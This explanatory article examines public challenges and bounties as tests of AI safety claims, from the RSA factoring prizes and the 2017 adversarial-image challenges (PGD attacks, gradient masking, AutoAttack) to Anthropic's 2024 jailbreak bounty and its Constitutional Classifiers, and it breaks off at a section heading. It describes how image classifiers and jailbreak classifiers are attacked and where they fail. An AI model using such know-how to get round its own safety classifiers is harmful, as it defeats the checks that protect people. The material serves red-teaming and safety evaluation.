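# Public challenges and bounties as tests of AI safety claims

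## What a public challenge tests

In a public challenge, the owner of a system makes a safety claim and invites outsiders to find a counterexample. The claim is that the system will not do some harmful thing, usually under stated conditions of attack. Some organisers offer a bounty, which is money for a counterexample that meets published rules, while others offer only a place on a list. The main cases in artificial intelligence date from 2017 onward. The early ones concerned programs that classify images, and the recent ones concern the large language models behind chatbots. The participants are red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

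AI researchers had a model for public challenges in cryptography. RSA Laboratories, part of a company that sold encryption products, opened the RSA Factoring Challenge in March 1991. It published large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash to whoever recovered the primes. RSA encryption is secure only if this task stays impractical. *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges* (Trei, 2001) listed new prizes, from $10,000 for a number of 576 binary digits (bits) to $200,000 for one of 2,048. Teams factored only two numbers on that list, RSA-576 and RSA-640, before the challenge closed in 2007. RSA-640 earned a $20,000 reward, according to MathWorld (2005). Teams have since factored RSA-704, RSA-768 and, in September 2026, RSA-896, too late for any prize. RSA-2048 was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*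 (2026).

### One success against any number of failures

The claim "nobody can break this system" covers every attack that anyone could try, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. One successful attack therefore refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because the untried attacks always outnumber the tried ones.

The attacks a challenge allows can vastly outnumber the ones people try. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to fool a program that reads handwritten digits by changing each pixel of an image by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, a single image would have 2^784 possible versions, or about 10^236, and the test set holds 10,000 images.

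The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) built an account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his view that no experience can verify a universal law, but one genuine counter-instance falsifies it. Popper called a theory corroborated if it withstands rigorous attempts at refutation, and scientists may keep it provisionally until something refutes it or a better theory comes along. But he held that surviving a test is no evidence that a theory is true. On his view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a thousand white swans do nothing to raise our confidence that all swans are white.

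Many philosophers think this too strict. Wesley Salmon, whose criticism the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, objected that corroboration only describes a theory's past performance, so Popper has given us no reason to rely on a corroborated theory when we predict what will happen next. The objection matters here because a developer deciding whether to release a model wants such a prediction. Failed attacks still seem to provide some evidence of security if a weak system would probably have fallen to them. The strength of that evidence depends on how severe the test was, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long complained that cracking contests are seldom severe.

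Popper's advice on procedure is easier to apply. He wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, and a bounty's published rules serve this purpose. Without them, a developer whose model gives an embarrassing answer can always reply that the answer was too vague to be dangerous. Popper also cared about what people do after a refutation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out from this where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Popper approved of this kind of rescue because it exposed the theory to a new test. A developer who repairs a safeguard after a successful attack and then opens the repaired version to attack is doing something similar. A developer who redefines success so that the attack no longer counts, and tests nothing further, is protecting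 the claim in the way Popper objected to.

### Checking a break and checking that there is none

Suppose a publisher announces that a 600-page book contains no misprints and offers to pay for any that a reader finds. If a reader reports one on page 212, line 9, the publisher can check it in seconds. If nobody reports any, the text may be clean, but it may also be that few people bought the book, that they skimmed it, or that they saw errors and didn't think the payment was worth the trouble of writing in. To tell these cases apart, the publisher would have to find out who read the book and how carefully, which is much harder than checking a line.

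In factoring, an answer can be much easier to check than to find. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number from the original RSA list. Anyone can confirm this with one division, which Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* calls "child's play". Finding the factor took about 4,900 days of computing on graphics processors and cost an estimated $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026).

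A team factored RSA-250 in 2020, but the slightly larger RSA-260 then went unfactored for six and a half years, until Lu's result. The long wait was more likely because few people had both the computers and a reason to use them on a prize list that had closed in 2007 than because RSA-260 was out of reach. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American that he would expect RSA-260 to need only about three times as much computation as RSA-250, and called the feat "certainly feasible".

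In AI, how hard it is to check a break depends on the kind of attack. The image challenges use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Checking these is nearly as easy as division. Entrants in the digit challenge emailed a file with altered versions of all the test images. A script confirmed that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 (the distortion limit, which researchers write as ε) and counted how many digits the network still classified correctly. The organisers assumed, without checking, only that changes this small would leave a 3 looking like a 3.

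Language models are harder to judge because an attack may work on one request and fail on the next. The attack is usually a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on all, or nearly all, of the forbidden questions in a domain such as chemical weapons. One forbidden answer disproves the claim that no jailbreak exists. Even hundreds of such answers would not disprove the claim that no universal jailbreak exists, unless a single strategy worked across the whole list of questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested the universal claim.

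The defence in that case was a pair of safety classifiers, which are separate models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and block whatever they classify as harmful. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples, which Claude generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Such a filter can always become more resistant to jailbreaks by blocking more, but a chatbot that refuses everything is useless. A claim of resistance therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks.

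A grader, which may be a person or another model, then has to decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count. For its public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic used Claude, which compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards and judged whether the two shared enough detail. The grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those on the fourth question, although most users in that position ran it again. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have come out differently on a rerun. This suggests that the grader was consistent, but has less bearing on whether it drew the line in the right place, since a strict grader and a lax one could both be consistent.

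Popper held that an observation refutes a theory only once people accept the observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared that acceptance to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by agreed rules on the evidence before them and which a later court may overturn. Checking a factor of RSA-260 requires no such judgment, but deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded usually does, and the developer who made the safety claim often appoints the judges.

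### What defines a challenge

Five things determine what a challenge tests: the exact claim, the access attackers get, the rule for what counts as a break, the reward, and who may enter. A break is an attack that meets the challenge's own definition of success. Here is how the organisers of four of the cases set these five things.

| Challenge | Claim | Access | Rule for a break | Reward | Who could enter |
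|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA numbers, 2001 list | Nobody can factor numbers of this size in practice | The number itself | Two primes whose product is the number | $10,000 to $200,000, depending on size | Anyone |
| Digit classifier, 2017 | The network still reads digits correctly when no pixel moves by more than 0.3 | Training code and network design; weights secret until October 2017 | No pass mark: entries ranked by how far they lower the network's accuracy | A place on the leaderboard | Any researcher |
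| Anthropic's bounty, 2024 | No universal jailbreak for ten forbidden questions | Use of the guarded model | Detailed answers to all ten from one jailbreak | Up to $15,000 | Independent jailbreakers, by invitation |
| Anthropic's demonstration, February 2025 | No universal jailbreak for eight forbidden questions | Use of the guarded model, with the grader's verdicts | Detailed answers to all eight; a higher prize if one strategy did it | $10,000 and $20,000 | Anyone, for seven days |

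The claim in such a table is nearly always narrower than the one people care about. Ten questions stand in for a whole field of dangerous knowledge, and a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel stands in for all the ways an image can mislead a machine. Rotating the digit or asking an eleventh question falls outside the contest.

The most established terms describe the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must work from the model's answers or from a substitute model. Madry and colleagues ran their challenge both ways. They first published the training code and the design of the network but kept the weights secret. They also published a digest of the model file, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone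 could later confirm that the network released in October 2017 was the one people had been attacking. In November they added a second leaderboard for white-box attacks on the same network. Resistance to white-box attack is the stronger claim, because an attacker with the weights can do everything an outsider can and more.

Contestants may have an easier or harder task than a real attacker. Anthropic argued that its demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told contestants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a malicious user could find out only by trying to carry out the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in ordinary service it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness they had found. Both points are fair, but a malicious user would have more than seven days.

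The reward and entry conditions shape the attacker pool, the people (and now AI systems) who try to break the target. These terms can change during a challenge. Anthropic opened its demonstration on 3 February 2025 without a prize and announced one two days later.

### Four forms

A leaderboard for attacks on a fixed model, such as the digit challenge, gives an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst permitted attack. If a valid attack leaves the network reading 93% of the digits correctly, its worst-case accuracy is 93% or lower, and each stronger attack lowers that bound. The contest gives no lower bound, so when the score stops falling, it may have reached the true value, or people may just have lost interest.

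The organiser of a one-off prize sets a target and a closing date, and the result is a yes or a no, depending on whether anyone breaks the target before then. Both of Anthropic's contests in the table took this form. The RSA list was a set of such prizes with an unusually distant closing date, and it had the advantage that its targets were published numbers, which could not change.

A standing bounty stays open indefinitely, and the developer usually keeps changing the model and its safeguards while it runs. An attack that fails in June may therefore have been tried on a different system from the one broken in March. When reports to the developer are confidential, as they often are, outsiders don't learn how many attacks succeeded or how many people tried.

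An arena is a standing platform where many attackers try to break many models. It is useful for measuring how often and how fast models break when attackers break them regularly. Organisers can report an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) or a discovery rate (the number of breaks found per unit of effort, such as an hour of work or a thousand queries). These rates allow comparison between models if the attackers were equally able and tried equally hard against each. If nobody has broken a model, both rates are zero, and organisers can't tell from them whether the model is robust or the attacks were inadequate.

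## Image classifiers opened to attack, 2017 to 2022

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, claimed to have trained image classifiers that keep much of their accuracy even when the attacker knows everything about them. Under the strongest attacks they ran, their best network for MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits, still classified more than 89% of the digits correctly. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, managed 46%. An ordinary network of the same design as the MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack.

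These percentages only measure how the networks did against attacks the group already had. To make claims about attacks other people might invent, the group needed an argument, which starts from how it trained the networks.

### Training against an attacker

A network normally learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training images. Madry and colleagues instead let an attacker alter each image first and then trained the network on the altered version. They wrote the goal as

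min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and E is the average over images. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of permitted changes. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimum, the trainer picks the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. If the trainer could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network, however the attacker searched for one.

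The set S limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. On MNIST the limit was 0.3, as in the digit challenge, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On CIFAR-10 it was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.03 on the MNIST scale, so the MNIST limit was roughly ten times as large. Mathematicians call the largest change to any single pixel the L∞ distance between two images.

Madry and colleagues could not compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image, it works like this:

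1. Start at a random point inside the limit, by adding a random permitted change to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would make the network's answer worse.
3. Move every pixel one small step in the worse direction.
4. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the limit allows, put it back at the edge of the limit.
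5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Each round computes x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) ), where α is the step size and Π is the projection from step 4. On MNIST the group used 40 rounds with a step of 0.01. A grey pixel with an original value of 0.50, for example, may range from 0.20 to 0.80. If it has reached 0.795 and its gradient is positive, the next step brightens it to 0.805 and the projection returns it to 0.80. An attacker can repeat the procedure from new random starting points, called restarts, and keep the altered image that does the most damage.

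During training, the group used PGD to alter each batch of images, then updated the weights on the altered images, a procedure now known as adversarial training. Under Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, an update that reduces the loss on the worst altered images also reduces the worst-case loss. The group acknowledged that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily. The networks had to be large, because small ones trained this way ended up assigning every image to the same class.

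PGD climbs to a peak in the loss but may miss higher ones. To check for them, the group ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss, whom they called a first-order adversary, will not find significantly better changes to an image than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every such attacker. They compared this with cryptography, where security also means security against an adversary with limited computing power.

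They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. All their evidence came from PGD. The agreement among 100,000 runs showed that PGD was consistent, but every run would miss a peak that gradients don't lead to. Attacks designed by other people were a better test, and the group asked for them.

### What the two challenges found

The MNIST challenge opened in late June 2017 and the CIFAR-10 challenge in July. Because the weights were secret, entrants had to prepare altered images against their own networks and hope they would also fool the target. The organisers started each leaderboard with a few standard attacks for comparison.

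The organizers had planned to run each challenge for about two months. In September 2017 they extended the MNIST challenge to 15 October, citing increased interest. They released its weights on 19 October. They also moved the CIFAR-10 deadline to 15 October after requests, but released that model's weights and stopped taking black-box entries only on 10 December. White-box leaderboards then replaced the black-box ones. The MNIST challenge accepted entries until 3 May 2022.

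| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change to each pixel | 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Lowest black-box accuracy in the 2017 paper | 95.4% | 64.2% |
| Lowest on the black-box leaderboard | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Lowest white-box accuracy in the 2017 paper | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Organisers' best first white-box attack on the released network | 89.62% | 47.04% |
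| Lowest white-box accuracy from later attacks | 88.00% (2021) | 44.00% (2020) |

Within about a week, Florian Tramèr, who worked on a rival form of adversarial training, had cut the digit classifier's accuracy to 93.54% with a black-box attack. Another black-box attack, AdvGAN, cut it to 92.76% in September. Over five months, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed only four attacks, all by the organisers. It did not record how many people had tried, so the lack of outside entries is little evidence of how hard the network was to fool.

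Later work suggests that the contest's procedure accounted for much of the networks' apparent robustness. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes an attack on the same two networks that ignored the published weights but queried the network many times about each image. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 47.16%, about what the organisers' first white-box attack had achieved, using an average of 569 queries for each image it fooled. On the digits it reduced accuracy to 91.47% with 233 queries. Entrants in 2017 received one set of predictions for each file they emailed, so each email gave them only one query per image. The 63.39% was a fair result for an attacker limited in this way, but not for one who can query a network freely.

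Accuracy under white-box attack fell much less. From the paper's figures, it fell by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. Those figures probably describe different copies of the networks from the secret ones, though, because the organisers' PGD attack with 50 restarts left the secret MNIST network at 89.62%, higher than the 89.3% the paper gives for only 20 restarts. Measured from the organisers' first attacks on the released networks, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST fall amounts to 162 more misread digits out of 10,000 after nearly four years of attempts, and about two thirds of it had happened by January 2019.

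*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports that ordinary PGD, carefully tuned, can reduce the digit network's accuracy to 88.21%, within about 0.2 points of the best score ever listed. This took 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or 1.8 million gradient computations per image. That was 360 times as many as the organisers' first entry had used, for a gain of 1.4 points. The same paper introduced a modified form of PGD that reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.03% with 180,000 gradient computations per image. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found better starting points for the search and reached 44.00% with 3,000. Their attack needed far less computation but was hardly any stronger, as one would expect if earlier attacks had already found most of the adversarial examples there were to find.

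On most readings the conjecture held up well, though no result could strictly have refuted it, because Madry and colleagues never said how large an improvement on PGD would count as "significantly better". The best evidence for it is probably Square Attack, which Francesco Croce submitted in January 2020. It uses no gradients, and it still left the digit network at 88.25% accuracy. When attacks that search in different ways reduce accuracy to nearly the same level, it is less likely that they are all missing the same stronger attack.

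The network's true worst-case accuracy may still be lower than any score on the board, because the leaderboard scored each attack separately. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that two attacks with similar scores on the same network may succeed on different images. If one attack fools the network on 1,200 digits and another fools it on a slightly different 1,200, an attacker who tries both on every image would fool it on more than 1,200.

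### Why the digit network held

The digit classifier was twice as accurate under attack as the photograph classifier, even though its attacker could change each pixel by ten times as much. Much of the difference comes from MNIST itself, where nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn black into dark grey and white into light grey, but a program can undo these changes by rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme.

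The secret digit network had learned something close to rounding. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes its first layer, where nearly all the filters had very small weights and only three contributed much to the output. One of the three computes approximately 0.6 × (x − 0.3) for a pixel of brightness x, and outputs zero whenever that is negative. The rules let the attacker raise a black pixel's brightness to at most 0.3, where the filter outputs zero, as it does for an untouched black pixel. A white pixel darkened to 0.7 still gives 0.24. The filter therefore removes the attacker's changes to the background before they reach the rest of the network.

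Other researchers confirmed that the MNIST network's robustness came almost entirely from rounding its inputs to black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network with no adversarial training reaches similar robustness if a program first rounds its inputs this way. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues likewise found the defended network not much better than simple rounding. Such rounding is not available for photographs, which use the whole range of brightness, and this is probably why the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half its test images under attack. Madry and colleagues had taken their findings overall as a sign that "secure neural networks are within reach", but the MNIST result, the more impressive of the two, turned out to be weak support for that.

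The filters also explain why the protection stopped so abruptly. Madry and colleagues had noticed that accuracy dropped sharply shortly beyond 0.3. A background pixel at 0.4 passes through the filter as 0.06 instead of zero. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L_1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to retrain the network for larger limits. At 0.3 it classified 91.14% of the altered digits correctly. At 0.4 it classified 11.35% correctly, whether or not the digits were altered, which is about what a network would score by giving the same answer every time. Above 0.5 the task becomes impossible, because the attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey. At 0.4 it should still be possible, since a black pixel can't get above 0.4 and a white one can't get below 0.6, so the collapse was probably a failure of the training method.

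### Outside the limit

Turning one white pixel black changes it by 1.0, which breaks the contest's rule even though a reader would hardly notice the change. Researchers also measure changes in other ways. The L0 distance counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Madry and colleagues had tested their digit network with L2 attacks and reported good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5, where some of the altered digits would confuse a person. Schott and colleagues instead found the network highly susceptible to L2 and L0 changes, and wrote that it had overfitted to the L∞ measure. It also classified unrecognisable images with high certainty.

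The two groups disagreed because the original test used PGD, which works badly on this network under other distance measures. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* traces this to the same three filters. Below its threshold, a filter's output is flat, so a small change to the pixel has no effect, and the gradient doesn't show the attacker that a large change would. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network looked strong against L2 attacks because the test used a weak one, and its designers had no sign of this until other people tried different attacks.

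Sharma and Chen dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change (L∞) and used a method that keeps the total change (L1) small. They prepared altered digits against three undefended networks, without using the defended network's weights, and then tried 1,000 of them on the defended network. At its strongest settings the attack fooled that network on more than 99% of the images, and one setting that succeeded on 99.6% changed the pixels by a total of about 58 on average. The contest's rule let an attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.3, a total of 235, so the attack used about a quarter of the permitted total but concentrated it in fewer pixels.

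Their claim that these changes are hard to see needs qualifying. The images they showed as evidence came from a gentler setting, with a total change of about 19, which succeeded only 39.9% of the time. Their observation that PGD leaves visible noise on a digit even at 0.3 is better supported. The limit was meant to cover changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, but it allowed some that are plain to see and forbade some that are much less conspicuous.

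Other attacks departed further from the rules. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes one that rotates a digit by 20 degrees, then applies a small permitted change. It got past both the Madry network and the paper's own rounding network. An attack in *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) put no limit on the size of the change and cut the Madry network's accuracy to 9.79%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. The paper acknowledges that comparing this result with the leaderboard is "a bit unfair".

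None of these results refutes the claim by Madry and colleagues, which covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and they had called richer measures of similarity an important direction for future work. But the results show that a user of the network could rely little on the claim, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

### A contest without a limit

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, without the usual limit on how far it could differ from a test image. Most of the group worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research team, and one member, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They gave two reasons for dropping the limit. First, a defence against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against small rotations, and defending against each new kind of change in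 turn gives no assurance about the next. Second, they calculated that the images within the usual limit make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images. The second reason is less persuasive than it sounds, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static, which a classifier doesn't need to get right.

The digit challenge limited how much an attacker could alter an image, so its organisers could assume that the altered image still showed the same digit. Without that limit, someone would have to look at every picture to check what it showed. Brown and colleagues therefore chose a question that people can answer easily, whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle.

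At least three human judges were to look at each image, which would count only if all of them were sure it contained a bird and no bicycle, or a bicycle and no bird. The object had to be real, not a toy or a painting, and had to fill at least half the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Either side could appeal to a review board. These rules made an attacker's job harder, since a single judge's doubt ruled out an image, but they also left little room for argument about whether an image had really fooled the model.

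The defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it lost if it called a bird a bicycle or a bicycle a bird even once. It could always safely abstain on a strange image. This makes the goal more realistic, because a system that abstains when it is unsure is much less dangerous than one that is confidently wrong. To prevent models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. This requirement serves the same purpose as measuring a chatbot's over-refusal rate. Attackers would get the complete model, including its weights and training code.

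The claim under test was also much stronger than the one Madry and colleagues had made, because a single confident mistake would defeat a defence. The Madry networks misread more than a tenth of the digits in the worst case, and the question there was whether the fraction was larger than the team thought.

Brown and colleagues planned to begin with a warm-up in which defences would face three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the image. The group expected people to find defences that beat only these attacks, and wrote one to demonstrate the problem. A few lines of code added random noise to the image and rounded the network's output to 0 or 1. This stopped both small-change attacks but made the model no harder to fool for an attacker who knew how it worked. Their paper describes the warm-up as a plan and gives no scores for outside defences.

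The main contest would begin once researchers could "conclusively beat these fixed attacks". Every few weeks the organisers would "stake" some promising defences by offering a small prize to the first team to break each one. The first defence to last 90 days after staking would win half of the total prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the attackers' prize itself, and would get the money back if nobody won it. This rule is clever because a team that doubted its defence would be reluctant to pay.

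In an ordinary bounty, the defender keeps the money if nobody succeeds, and so has little reason to attract strong attackers. Here the defender earns money when attackers fail, so it is more important to know how hard they tried. As safeguards, Brown and colleagues planned to publish each week's attacks, require every new defence to withstand all the earlier ones, and re-examine every rejected image before paying out. But only teams with a published preprint would have been able to submit attacks directly, and everyone else would have had to write to the review board. With several defences staked at once and only small prizes for breaking each, one could have lasted 90 days because the attackers were busy with the others.

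In 2018 the organisers had not yet decided the size of the prize, and they set no opening date. It is unclear whether the prize phase ever opened. If it did not, the lack of a winner is no evidence that an image classifier without confident mistakes cannot be built.

### From contests to standard attacks

Other organisers also ran two-sided contests, but without unrestricted images. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes one in which some teams submitted models and others submitted attacks that could observe only a model's final decision. Such a contest produces better models and better attacks at the same time, but each side's score depends on who else enters.

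In a competition at CVPR 2021, a large computer-vision conference, entrants submitted attack programs, which the organisers ran on defence models they had chosen. The first stage used 15 models, 13 trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A public leaderboard scored the programs on 1,000 images from each collection. The best 100 teams went on to a second stage, and a third followed, with different models each time, including some the organisers kept secret. The attacks were white-box, and the secret models tested whether they worked in general or had only been tuned to the networks on the first list. The 2017 challenges had instead used secrecy to make the attacker's task harder. The 2021 competition ranked attacks and did not test any developer's safety claim.

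By then researchers could also run a strong attack without holding a contest. The 2020 paper on parameter-free attacks had introduced AutoAttack, which combines two automatic versions of PGD with two existing attacks, one of them Square Attack. An image counts as safe only if all four fail on it. The designers fixed every setting in advance, so researchers don't have to tune the attacks and can't weaken the test by tuning them badly. They chose attacks that work differently because some networks defeat one or another of them almost completely. In their tests, at least one of the four always worked well.

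RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published defences. Its CIFAR-10 list, which uses the same limit of 8 as Madry and colleagues, includes a network from their 2017 paper whose accuracy falls to 44.04% under AutoAttack. This may well be the challenge network, or a close relative. If it is, an automatic program came within 0.04 points of what several years of public attacks had achieved, without needing entrants, which would help explain why contests of the 2017 kind went out of use.

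The standard suite also showed that many published claims were weak. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, near the bottom of the list, have between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under attack. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences. An ordinary network with no defence scores 0%. New attackers later broke published defences for language models in a similar way.

Like the leaderboards before it, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, and sometimes a loose one. Adding an attack prepared on a related network lowered the score of one defence, published in 2021, from 71.28% to 64.20%, and that of another from 18.50% to 7.40%. In 2024 a defence scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it at the top of the list, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%. Researchers who attack defences by hand have found that no single strategy works against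 all of them and that each needs its own tuning. RobustBench therefore supplements its standard test with a public challenge, inviting outsiders to submit adapted attacks, and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This is partly to stop people from designing defences that do well only against AutoAttack.

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 list had 99 entries, and the network from the 2017 paper ranked 79th. The top network, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, nearly 30 points more than the 2017 network. It still misclassified more than a quarter of the images when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The newest entries date from 2024.

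## Anthropic's 2024 bounty, whose full prize went unclaimed

In August 2024 Anthropic invited outside researchers to attack a safeguard meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. The company's announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and gave researchers until 16 August to apply for an invitation. HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for other companies, managed the program. Axios, which broke the news in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

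Anthropic had not yet released the safeguard, so participants attacked it in a controlled environment. The announcement mentioned cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, but the test that followed covered only CBRN.

### Why only universal jailbreaks counted

The safety claim was that no single jailbreak would work on all ten forbidden questions, though jailbreaks might work on some of them. Anthropic defended this choice by saying it was worried about people without expert training who want to carry out a long technical process. They would need reliable answers because they can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, specific answers because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out a procedure, and help with nearly all of the many steps. A jailbreak that works on only two of the ten questions wouldn't give them enough help to finish the process.

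Anthropic illustrated the point with a simple model. The attacker must complete N steps in a row. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with a half-detailed one, and 5% of the time otherwise. An unguarded model always gives full answers. For the guarded model, Anthropic took the bounty's best participant as its guide and assumed full answers on 60% of the steps and half answers on the other 40%. The chance of completing one step is then

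0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, using the unguarded model and 0.77^50, or about two in a million, using the guarded one. The guarded model therefore reduces the chance of success by a factor of about 36,000. Anthropic's own simulation gave a median reduction factor of about 100,000.

This number depends heavily on the assumptions. Over ten steps, the same arithmetic gives a reduction of only about eight times. The model also assumes that one failed step ends the project. If the attacker could try each step twice, independently, the 50-step reduction would shrink from 36,000 times to about 13. Anthropic called the model illustrative and acknowledged that real attackers could probably recover from some errors by asking again. The argument for worrying most about universal jailbreaks still looks sound, but the model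 is weak evidence of how much the classifiers would protect against an attacker who could get partial answers.

Anthropic did not claim that a universal jailbreak was impossible. *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (Heaven, 2025) quotes Mrinank Sharma, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the system was not "bulletproof" and that the question was how much effort a jailbreak would take. He argued that requiring enough effort deters a lot of people.

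### Two classifiers and a list of rules

The two safety classifiers were separate from Claude's own training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic called them Constitutional Classifiers after its "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbidden content includes ways to acquire restricted chemicals.

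Anthropic turned the rules into training data. A version of Claude without safety training wrote questions covering each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Anthropic then multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It added attacks that a language model had invented, along with many harmless conversations so that the classifiers would learn what to let through. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

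Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers, both built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were to guard. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it. After every token (a word or a piece of one), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Anthropic trained it to minimise

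L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_(T'=1…T) L_BCE( y, p(y = 1 | t_1 … t_T') )

Here t_1 … t_T' are the first T' tokens of an answer that is T tokens long, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. L_BCE is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. Because the sum runs over every T', the classifier has to predict after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which Anthropic kept, with weight λ, to stabilize training. During training, Anthropic gradually switched from scoring the latest estimate to scoring the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system runs in deployment, where a single high estimate stops the answer and text already shown to the user can't be taken back.

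The output classifier can stop many known universal jailbreaks, however the attacker phrases the request. The input classifier is mainly meant to catch attempts to evade the output classifier. Neither judged a question and its answer together, and in 2026 Anthropic said this was part of why the system was vulnerable. Participants in 2024 did not turn this weakness into a universal jailbreak of the classifiers, perhaps because the prototype was so strict.

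### Who attacked, and for how long

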